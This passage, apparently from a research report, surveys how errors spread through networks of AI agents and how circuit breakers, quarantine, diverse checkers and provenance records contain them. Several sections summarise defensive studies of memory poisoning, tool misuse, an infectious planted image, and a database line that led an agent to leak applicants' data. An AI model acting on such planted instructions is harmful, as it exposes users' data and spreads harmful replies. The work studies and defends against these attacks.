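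Good records can help single agents complete more tasks. Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents without memory succeeded in about 41% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that could look up records of their earlier attempts and 49.0% for agents that stored only general rules drawn from those attempts. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote new advice for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards. The furniture company could similarly keep the invoice in its store and have agents read the price from it each time, although a smudge could still mislead them.

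Another of their tests compared correct and wrong instructions on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The agent succeeded in 23% of tasks without instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with correct instructions and only one fewer with wrong ones, and the latter difference could be chance. But the test used each set of instructions only once per task and saved nothing afterwards, so errors could not accumulate.

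Removing records can also make an agent more accurate. When Xiong and colleagues removed records that agents rarely used or that had led to poor results, the patient-records agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%, and its store shrank from 1,012 records to 248. The improvement depended on the strict check. When a language model judged the results instead, the same clean-up lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 29.5%.

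## Circuit breakers

Cleaning up a shared memory requires knowing which records are wrong, but a circuit breaker can act before anyone knows. Like the household switch that cuts off excess current, it trips when a measurement crosses a limit, and people look for the cause afterwards. Programmers and stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, though very little of that experience involves AI agents.

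### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states in detail. Their names follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed circuit.

| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts recent failures | Too many failures within a set time open it |
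| Open | They fail at once, without reaching the service | A timer runs out |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through | Enough successes close it, and one failure opens it again |

An administrator can also close the breaker by hand or force it open.

According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025), the circuit breaker in one of its programming toolkits opens by default for five seconds if 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds. It ignores any period with fewer than 100 calls, because a few chance failures could otherwise open it. If the furniture company's agents called their stock tool 40 times in 30 seconds, the breaker would stay closed even if every call failed. The furniture company could lower the minimum, but Microsoft advises against using a breaker for services that receive less than about one call a second.

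### Why a false statement passes

This design suits services that crash or respond slowly. The calling program stops waiting for answers that won't come, and the service gets time to recover.

A false statement produces neither an error nor a delay. An agent that asks the store for the supplier's price gets the false answer "€1,450" promptly and in the right format, so the breaker counts a success. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes an agent that made 54 successful calls in a loop until a person noticed. The paper concludes that a breaker that measures the error rate "observes nothing" in such cases. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), various checks found problems in 55 of 107 sessions with an agent, but the check on how the agent's steps ran flagged only six.

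The half-open state fails for the same reason. If someone cut off the channel because of the wrong price, a trial message repeating that price would arrive without an error, and the breaker would close and let messages through again. An agent breaker therefore needs a signal other than delivery errors, and a person has to check the claim before resetting the breaker.

### Trading halts on stock exchanges

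Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that stop trading when prices fall too far, even if every order is valid.

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

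The exchanges took decades to settle on these limits, as the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. They first set the limits in index points, and the lower one, 250 points, was a 12% fall in 1988. By October 1997 they had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. When the index fell that far, trading halted for half an hour, and 24 minutes after it resumed, the index reached the second limit and the market closed for the day. The exchanges decided that the limits were too low and too close together, and raised the lower one to 10%. In May 2010, prices fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges reduced the lower limit to 7%.

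That limit halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after the market opened. Prices fell further after every halt but never reached the 13% limit, and price swings soon subsided. The MWCB Working Group, whose members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

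China's experience was much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% change in the country's main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% change ended it for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the first limit at 1:12 pm and the second at 1:33 pm, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 am, with about a minute of trading in between. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports that the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. The regulator's spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good.

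### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Jian and colleagues found some evidence of it in China. As the index approached a limit, ordinary price variation stayed the same, but sudden jumps became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of offers did not grow. In a comparison period without the breaker, an index fall to the same level had no significant effect on jumps. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts added to volatility. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, predicted the effect with a mathematical model and found support for it in market data.

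The American halts are evidence of the opposite. On 11 March 2020 the index fell by 6.07% without reaching the limit. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the four halts. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush.

The limits may explain much of the difference. China's were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, as it did in America in 1997. A trader who had sat through the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. The American limits are now six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

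Agents that know about a limit might act early, before it is reached. For example, an agent told that the ordering tool shuts off once the day's orders reach €20,000 might place tomorrow's order today. No published trial has tested this.

### AI traders in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested circuit breakers on AI traders. They first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares of a company after a fake headline about an investigation into it. The models usually sold all of them. The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions with the same probabilities.

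With 400 agents, the headline made the price fall by about 9.6%. Adding a breaker that froze the agents' orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell by more than three standard deviations within a minute reduced the fall to 1.1%. The breaker followed a fixed rule instead of consulting a language model, which could have been too slow. One popular trading system took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

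A copy of the rule that US exchanges use to pause trading in individual stocks was never triggered in 300 runs with the headline. The rule pauses trading when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

A breaker's effect also depends on what it does after tripping. Wang and Saxena compared two responses to a 3% loss. When agents stopped trading, they no longer deepened crashes that had begun elsewhere. When they sold their shares automatically, each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half.

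Wang and Saxena argue from this that harm spread by correctly working agents requires controls on the channel, because there is no compromised agent to find and isolate. The experiment supports such controls, but agents' own judgement can also help. When the researchers replayed two real hoaxes, one model held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the report needed confirmation. A market of that model's agents did not react to either hoax.

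The simulation also overstates the breaker's value in two ways. In most runs, all the agents made decisions on the same four-minute cycle. When their cycles varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, even without a breaker. The market also contained traders who knew what the shares were worth and bought whenever the price was too low, so a pause gave them time to correct it. Nobody at the furniture company automatically compares prices with invoices, so a pause there helps only if someone uses it to open the invoice.

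### What an agent breaker could measure

The table lists possible signals, with made-up limits for the furniture company.

| Signal | Example of a limit | What it would miss | What it would wrongly halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents repeating one new claim | Seven agents in an hour | The same error in other words | True news that everyone needs |
| Writes to a store | 500 records in an hour | A single wrong record | A planned import of old files |
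| Spending | €20,000 in a day | Many small wrong orders | A large seasonal order |
| Irreversible actions | 30 payments in an hour | One wrong payment | Month-end bills |
| Disagreement with an outside source | A price 50% below the last invoice | An error that the source shares | A real discount |

Only the comparison with an outside source depends on whether a claim is true. The other signals measure volume, as do the limits on how many routes a network accepts from a neighbour. Volume signals work best against runaway programs. Wang and Saxena recount that in 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, costing the firm over $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second, so even a breaker with a generous limit would have tripped almost immediately.

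Loops are harder to recognise. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, compared a rule for spotting repeated actions with human judgement on 15 long runs. The two agreed on 12. The rule flagged legitimate work, such as formatting table cells one by one, and missed agents that kept switching between wrong approaches. The study recommends measuring progress instead, for example by checking whether files have changed.

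Any limit also has to keep up with normal activity. The fixed limits of 1988 became too tight as the market grew, but a limit that adjusts constantly can adjust to the fault as well. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes a system meant to split the work of overloaded agents. Its limit was the 95th percentile of all load measurements so far, so under a lasting overload the limit rose too and the system never reacted. The developers fixed this by calculating the limit once, after a warm-up period, and freezing it. American exchanges similarly calculate their limits from the previous day's closing price and keep them fixed all day.

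*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of agents. They would respond to a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking most of the resources, or unusually fast creation of new tools. They would start with mild measures, such as higher fees or a limit on an agent's requests, and use a full pause last. Agent Mesh has separate breakers at several levels, from a whole run down to a single session with a tool, each with its own signal and budget.

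### A trial with many false alarms

No published trial has tested a breaker that counts how many agents repeat a claim. The closest is a test of halts between agents in *Maat* (Elina, 2026). Elina's system checks each message that passes work to the next agent against written rules, such as a maximum customer discount, and can stop the work if a message breaks one. The checks use no language model, and they miss false statements that break no rule.

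Elina ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including invoicing and hospital triage, with errors planted in the data. The first version of the paper reported that all six workflows did better with halts. Elina then discovered that some of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a success, even if it stopped correct work.

Of the 94 halts, 35 were false alarms. When Elina counted those as failed work, the system did worse than having no checks in four of the six workflows. The false alarms were caused by faults in the checks, which Elina has since corrected. She has replayed the saved outputs but has not yet reported new live runs.

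### The cost of delay

Even a breaker with a perfect signal takes time to act. In the example with R = 2, the number of affected agents grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. A breaker that trips at 7 and takes one round to shut the channel leaves 15 affected agents. If it trips at L affected agents and takes d rounds to act, the total is

(L + 1) · 2^d − 1

| Trips at | Acts at once | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
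|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 7 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| 15 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |

Each round of delay roughly doubles the total. Lowering the breaker's threshold from 7 to 3 helps exactly as much as acting one round sooner. A person who needs five minutes to approve a shutdown will be far too late in a group chat, where a round takes seconds, but will have plenty of time in a data store that agents read once a week.

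After the channel shuts, the 15 agents still rely on the wrong figure. If the channel reopens before anyone corrects them, the spread resumes.

A milder response would be to slow the channel. Suppose the breaker lets only one agent read each output instead of four. R then falls from 2 to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The eight most recently affected agents pass the error to four more on average, those four pass it to two, and so on, adding about eight in total. The error stops after reaching about 23 agents instead of 15, but the others can keep working.

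### When most alarms are false

Agents mostly repeat claims because the claims are useful, and most useful claims are true. For example, a new delivery date may reach every agent in a company within an hour. If 1 in 100 widely repeated claims is false, a breaker that trips on repetition alone halts 99 true claims for each false one.

A second signal improves this ratio. Suppose the breaker trips only if a widely repeated claim also disagrees with an outside source, and that this comparison flags a share s of false claims and a share f of true ones. For each false claim it halts, the breaker then halts

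99 · f / s

true ones. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that is 5.5. To get down to one true claim for each false one, f would have to be about 0.009, or fewer than one true claim in a hundred.

Whether even 99 false alarms for each false claim is acceptable depends on how long each check takes and how much harm the claim would do. If an employee needs two minutes to check a claim, the company spends 200 minutes for each false one it finds. That would be worthwhile if the claim were about to make the company order a large number of unwanted chairs, but not if it were a misspelt street name. The employee may also stop checking carefully. Wang and Saxena make this point about hospitals, where a reviewer who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is unlikely to notice a single bad one.

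False alarms also add up when a breaker checks continuously. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) tested software that decides when to cut the power on an electricity grid. The software gave a false alarm in 2.05% of checks, but it wrongly cut the power in 8 of the 11 test runs that had no grid fault. If checks are independent, a 2.05% rate gives a 73% chance of at least one false alarm in 63 checks.

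The breaker in Wang and Saxena's market also tripped without any shock, because the agents' own trades moved the price. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 agents 0.6 times on average with one model and 2.4 times with another. Raising the limit from three to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

Operators can require several alarms in a row before a circuit breaker trips. The system for overloaded agents requires three. If false alarms occur independently at 2% of checks, three in a row occur about eight times in a million. But with one check per round, the number of affected agents grows from 15 to 63 during the wait for two more alarms.

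### What should keep running

A breaker can let some activity continue. Microsoft notes that while a breaker is open, a program can use a saved answer or record its requests for later. During the American halts, traders could cancel old orders, and many exchanges kept accepting new ones for when trading resumed. Since October 2020, trading in futures on the index has resumed five minutes before share trading, so that traders have a recent price to go by.

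The furniture company could similarly block new orders and payments but let its agents read, draft and cancel orders. The wrong price then couldn't lead to a purchase, and a false alarm would delay only the orders. But agents would still copy the price into drafts and messages, so the number of affected agents would keep doubling.

If writes to the shared store were blocked but reads were allowed, an agent could still find €1,450 there and place a bad order, but it could not save a new record that misleads the next agent. Existing records would keep misleading the agents that read them, so the number of affected agents would rise steadily instead of doubling.

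Blocking both actions and writes would therefore be safer than blocking either one, and less disruptive than shutting everything down. The company would need an exception for corrections, so that an employee who finds the right price can enter it. Rosen's proposed safe state for the ARPANET's machines made a similar exception by letting the control centre reload them.

The shutdown also has to cover every channel that can carry the error. In March 2020, the Chicago exchange where the index contracts trade did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four halts. Agents whose group chat is shut down may likewise continue in a shared document that the breaker doesn't monitor.

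## Quarantine of outputs and agents

Quarantine holds back only what is unchecked or suspect, whereas a circuit breaker stops true and false messages alike. An operator can hold a single item, isolate an agent, or divide the network into compartments with few links between them.

Holding an item delays the agents that need it. If the furniture company holds every price until someone has compared it with the invoice, the budget agent waits just as long for €14,500 as for €1,450. Holding single claims instead of whole messages causes less delay, but in the tests on agent frameworks, checking every claim used almost three times as many tokens as the quickest mode.

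Isolating an agent stops all its work, including work unrelated to the error. Its earlier outputs also stay in circulation. An agent that takes over its unfinished tasks may continue the mistake, as agents often did in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Compartments have drawbacks even when nothing is wrong. A correction or useful discovery in one compartment doesn't reach the others, and an agent in each compartment has to read the invoice separately.

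### How good a check has to be

Take the example in which each affected agent passes the error to two others. If the company checks every output before other agents can read it, and the check catches a share c of the faulty ones, then

R = 2(1 − c)

R falls below 1 only if c is more than 50%. At 60%, R is 0.8 and the error affects about five agents in all. At 40%, R is 1.2 and the error keeps spreading, but the number of newly affected agents takes almost four rounds to double instead of one.

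The check has to cover derived items as well as the original. If the company checked only the figures that agents copy from invoices, a check that catches 60% of errors would miss the other 40%, and those would then spread through budgets and letters at R = 2.

The formula also leaves out the correct items that a check rejects. A check that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

### Checks before a record enters memory

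In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a check on what agents write to memory. A language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the source supports a new fact. It does this five times, which takes about a third of a second, and the fact enters memory if the average rating reaches a threshold, normally 0.7.

The researchers took facts from real conversations and made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. The catch rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

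| Model | Long conversations: false facts caught | True facts rejected | Short personal chats: false facts caught | True facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 42% | 46% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 40% | 66% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 32% | 56% | 7% |

In the long conversations, the check rejected well over 50% of the false facts with every model, but it also rejected between a third and a half of the true facts, often because the speakers had only implied them. In the short chats, it kept nearly all the true facts, but with two of the four models it rejected less than 50% of the false ones. That test had only 41 false facts, so the true rate behind a measured 46% or 56% could be on either side of the 50% threshold.

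The tests were easier than normal use in one respect, because the researchers had already put the true facts in the store, so the model could notice a contradiction. If the store's first record of the price is the wrong figure, €1,450, the same comparison would count against the correct one. Similarly, the majority rule that Chen and colleagues tested protected errors in stores that began mostly wrong.

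The check lowered the share of false records from 50% to 1.2% on short invented texts that stated every fact plainly, so Zhang and Li recommend it for facts from documents and tools. That includes invoices, but a model that misreads the smudge once may misread it again when it checks.

Other checks mainly test whether a record is worth keeping. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines five scores: usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of information. The system admitted 97% of the records worth keeping, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping, and each decision took 2.6 seconds. Removing the support score hardly changed the results. That score measures how many words a record shares with the conversation in the same order, so a sentence with "€1,450" in place of "€14,500" would score almost as well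 as the true one.

### Why an average catch rate misleads

A check that catches 60% of errors may have a 60% chance of catching each one, or it may always catch the same 60% and never the rest. The second case is likely if the checker runs the same model as the writer. The errors it never catches spread at R = 2, as if there were no check.

| After round | Average number affected if each error has a 60% chance of being caught every time | Average number affected if the check always misses the same 40% |
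|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 819 |

The figures in the last column are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (2^(n+1) − 1) for round n. The two columns are identical after one round, so a test of a single handover can't show which case applies. To find out, the company would have to follow the errors that got through the check and see whether it catches them the next time.

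Repeating the check helps only if the second check can catch errors that the first missed. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, which lowers R from 2 to 0.32. If both checks miss the same errors, those errors still spread at R = 2. Real checkers probably fall between these two cases, because a checker that misses an error may notice it after another agent rewords it.

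### How far models share errors

Models overlook their own mistakes more often than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves than if another model had, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was.

A different model is therefore a better checker, but often not by much. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues examined, two models from the same company picked the same wrong answer only about seven percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the other, the difference was about two points. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

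To find a way to choose models that fail differently, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the replies of 38 recent models in pairs, since two texts with similar patterns compress better together. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and pairs with the most different patterns scored 0.086, so choosing models by this measure roughly halved shared errors beyond chance. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning had almost no effect.

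Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. If the errors of k checkers have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured φ = 0.391 for nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles.

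A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which.

### Tests, databases and people

The paper on Colombian law concludes that improvement has to come from better models or from outside evidence. A new checker improves a quarantine only to the extent that it catches errors the old one misses. If a database comparison catches only 55% of the errors that the company's model never notices, R for those errors falls from 2 to 0.9. Adding ten more copies of the model would leave R at 2, because they would miss the same errors.

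A database or a test can catch a faulty output because it doesn't depend on how a model reads a text. A comparison with the supplier's last invoice would flag a 90% fall in price, however convincing the agent's note is. A lookup on npm would have shown that react-codeshift did not exist. But a new supplier has no earlier invoice, and a database doesn't help if an agent filled it from the same misreading.

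People can also misread a smudged invoice, but they can phone the supplier. They are also the slowest checkers, so it makes sense to ask them narrow questions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes having one component search widely for possible errors and another decide whether each suspected error is real. An employee can tell in seconds whether an invoice says €1,450 or €14,500, but checking a whole budget for errors could take an hour.

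### Where to put a few checks

A company that can't check everything should start with the outputs with the most readers. Suppose ten hubs in a network of 100 agents have 22 readers each, and the other 90 agents have two each. The average fan-out is 4. If readers adopt the error half the time and every agent is equally likely to be a reader, R is 2. A perfect check on the ten hubs lowers the average fan-out to 1.8 and R to 0.9. A perfect check on ten of the other agents lowers R only to 1.9.

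However, a company that checks fewer outputs needs a check that catches a larger share of their errors. The unchecked agents alone account for 0.9 of R, so the hubs can add no more than 0.1, which requires the check to catch more than 91% of the hubs' errors.

A shared store is another good place to check outputs, because checking a new record once protects every agent that reads it later. This check does not cover records already in the store.

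A check before an irreversible action, such as a payment or a large order, does not change R, but it can stop the most expensive consequence even when every earlier check has failed. The company should therefore have one even if the rest of its quarantine works well.

### When the queue grows too long

One objection to quarantine is that reviewers can't keep up with the outputs it holds. If agents send 100 outputs an hour to quarantine and reviewers can check only 60, the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 after eight hours.

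If the company releases anything that has waited an hour, 40% of outputs go out unchecked, the overall catch rate falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and R is 1.04. If reviewers instead hurry through all 100 outputs and catch 45% of the errors, R is 1.1. In both cases R is above 1, so the check fails to stop the spread.

Returning items that expire before review to the agents that wrote them would contain the errors but lose 40% of the agents' work. A compromise is to release the items for reading and drafting, marked as unchecked, and hold any payments and orders that depend on them for a reviewer. This limits the damage more than the spread, as does a circuit breaker that blocks only orders.

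A delay has some value even without a check. R stays at 2, but if each round takes an hour longer, an employee who happens to notice the wrong price has more time to act before it spreads far.

False alarms lengthen the queue, as they do with circuit breakers. If 1 in 100 new facts is false, a check with the same rates as Qwen in the long conversations would hold about 59 true facts for each false one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when models reviewed AI-written work, about three-quarters of the errors they reported were false alarms, whether the reviewer was the same model as the writer or a different one.

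### Replacing the source and repairing the others

When an error has spread, an operator can isolate or repair the agents themselves. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) treats the attacker that starts a false claim differently from the agents it persuades. If the operator removes only the attacker, the persuaded agents keep spreading the claim. In the paper's tests, leaving those agents alone raised the final share of affected agents by 11% in attacks through memory and 30% in attacks through tools.

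The defence uses a small neural network, trained on labelled examples, to track how each agent's messages change from round to round. It also uses the map of which agents talk to which, assuming that an agent can have picked up the claim only from a neighbour. The defence keeps all the links between agents open, but replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of the persuaded agents.

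The researchers compared this with G-Safeguard, which cuts suspected agents' links, and AgentXposed-Kick, which expels those agents. The table shows the share of agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | Expelling suspects | Cutting links | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
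| Misleading arguments about mathematics | 18.0% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 50.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False records in memory | 38.3% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Expelling suspects doubled the share of wrong answers in mathematics, perhaps because it removed agents that had the right answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of INFA-Guard's advantage comes from repairing agents, because the three defences also differ in how they find suspects. INFA-Guard added 7.2% to the tokens the agents read and 9.3% to those they wrote. Without retraining, it lowered the share of wrong answers from 20.9% to 9.1% among 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% among 50.

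These were all deliberate attacks, and the method would work less well on accidental errors. The agent that misread the invoice may be the only one with information about the supplier, so replacing it with a copy of the delivery agent would remove that information along with the error. The assumption about neighbours also fails when an agent gets a wrong figure from a file or a tool. INFA-Guard might then treat the affected agent as a false alarm or wrongly identify one of its neighbours as the source.

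### Simulating an agent's next conversations

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) diagnoses agents before they talk to anyone. Its 128 agents each keep an album of ten images and meet in random pairs. In each pair, one agent picks an image from its album, asks the other about it and passes on a copy. The attacker plants an image that the agents' search picks repeatedly and that makes them give harmful replies.

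Before each round, every agent simulates conversations between four invented characters. A healthy agent picks different images for different characters and gives varied replies. If both the images and the replies are unusually alike, the defence treats the agent as infected. If an infected agent's replies have changed sharply since the previous round, the defence deletes the newest image and conversation. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and repeats this until three or fewer suspect images remain, then deletes them.

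The image reached all 128 agents when there was no defence, but no more than seven (5.47%) were ever infected in 64 rounds when the defence was used. Ma and colleagues report a time overhead of 2.0 times. In a separate test of the repairs, the defence removed 97.7% of the planted images but kept only 80.6% of the good ones. It also wrongly flagged about 6% of healthy agents per check, so a healthy agent would be misdiagnosed about four times in 64 rounds, on average.

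The diagnosis depends on the planted image making an agent repetitive, which an ordinary wrong price wouldn't do. Even a healthy agent should give the same answer to four characters who ask what the supplier charges.

### Dividing the network

Compartments limit the spread even of errors that no checker recognises. Suppose the company has 64 agents in eight groups of eight, and an error that enters a group soon affects all eight agents. Each group sends one report to one other group, which adopts an error in it half the time. An affected group then affects an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5), so the error reaches about two groups in total, or 16 agents, even if nobody checks the reports. If each group sent its report to four others, R between groups would be 2 again.

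The company can then save its best checks for the reports that pass between groups, and let agents within a group exchange messages freely. A staged release applies the same idea temporarily, since the first machines to receive a change form a compartment until the operator extends the change to other machines.

The division fails if the groups share anything else. A mistake in a price list that all 64 agents read would reach every group at once. An operator also has to test whether the groups are separate, because OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a message board.

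## Provenance and the recall of derived records

Checks and compartments slow the spread of an error, but they don't help the agents it has already reached. The furniture company can withdraw the budget, the letter to the bank and the stock order, all based on the misread €1,450, only if it has a provenance record that connects them with the invoice.

A provenance record can show who produced an item, which earlier items went into it, and how far other agents may trust or use it. The budget, for instance, comes from the budget agent, rests on the supplier's price and last year's sales, and is good enough for internal planning but not for the bank. One of these facts does not establish the others, just as the true origin of an internet route does not show that a network had permission to pass it on. A recall relies mostly on the list of earlier items. If the company instead withdrew everything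 produced by the agent that misread the invoice, it would lose that agent's correct prices and keep the wrong budget, which a different agent wrote.

### Beliefs that keep their reasons

Jon Doyle worked on this problem at MIT in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes his truth maintenance system as an independent module that managed the beliefs of a problem-solving program. The module stored each belief with the reasons for it, called justifications. When a belief's justification no longer held, the module withdrew the belief unless it had another justification.

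Suppose the furniture company believes that the supplier is cheap because the invoice was for €1,450. Correcting the invoice removes the belief, though it could stay if the company had also compared the supplier's price list with those of three rivals. But two beliefs must not justify each other. If the budget assumes that the supplier is cheap, the company can't use the budget as a reason to keep that belief.

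According to *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), a program that runs into a contradiction can also use the recorded reasons to find the assumptions behind any belief. It can then go straight back to one of those assumptions instead of undoing its latest steps one by one.

The web standards body W3C published a standard vocabulary for such records much later, in *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV-DM describes entities (such as an invoice or a budget), the activities that create and use them, and the people or programs responsible, and it links each entity to those it came from. Readers can use this information to judge how far to trust an item. Unlike Doyle's system, PROV-DM only describes provenance and withdraws nothing when an entity turns out to be wrong.

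An input can affect an output without justifying it, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, distinguishes influence from support. A recall uses influence to find everything that may be wrong and support to help decide what can stay. Few of the 71 works reviewed reported any protection against tampering with the records.

### Labels that limit what data may trigger

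Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, label data with its provenance and check the labels before an agent acts. Both aim to stop attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. An item made from several others gets the strictest combination of their labels, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy, such as "make a payment only if the decision to pay came from trusted data".

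Applied simply, this rule would stop an agent from paying or sending anything once it had read one untrusted email, because everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a named container and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can attach the container to a message without reading the text inside. If the plan depends on the text's content, a separate model without tools reads it and can be limited to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no.

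Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. Hiding data made the tasks harder, and with the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer of them than a basic planner. With the checks on, it completed 8% more than the basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1, both models from 2024, presumably because the checks blocked so many of the basic planner's actions.

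In CaMeL, a model writes the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks the policies before every tool call. The paper describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the loss comparatively modest.

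Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the labels can disappear between agents. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and the coordinator included a summary in its written instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole text as its user's orders, including a line planted in the database, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

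The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels so that the data keeps its labels. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The remedy reduced the performance of the strongest models slightly and that of weaker models more.

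Labels are less useful against honest mistakes, because they limit what a figure may trigger but don't show whether it is correct. If the furniture company labels everything from invoices untrusted, its policy will block an order whether it is based on €1,450 or €14,500. If it labels invoices trusted, both orders will go through. The label becomes useful once an employee checks a figure against the invoice before marking it as fit for ordering.

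### Which inputs did the model use?

Provenance is harder to record for a language model's output than for the sum of two numbers. The sum depends only on those numbers, but a language model draws on everything in its context, and nobody can tell which parts shaped a given sentence. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the labels of everything the model had read. Costa and colleagues accept that this can be overcautious.

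In a recall, such caution is expensive. In the example with R = 2, where four agents read each output, there are 31 affected agents after four rounds. If the company logs every reading as a derivation, the log leads from the first wrong figure to

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341

agents. A recall based on it would withdraw the work of 310 unaffected agents, including some that had read the figure and rejected it.

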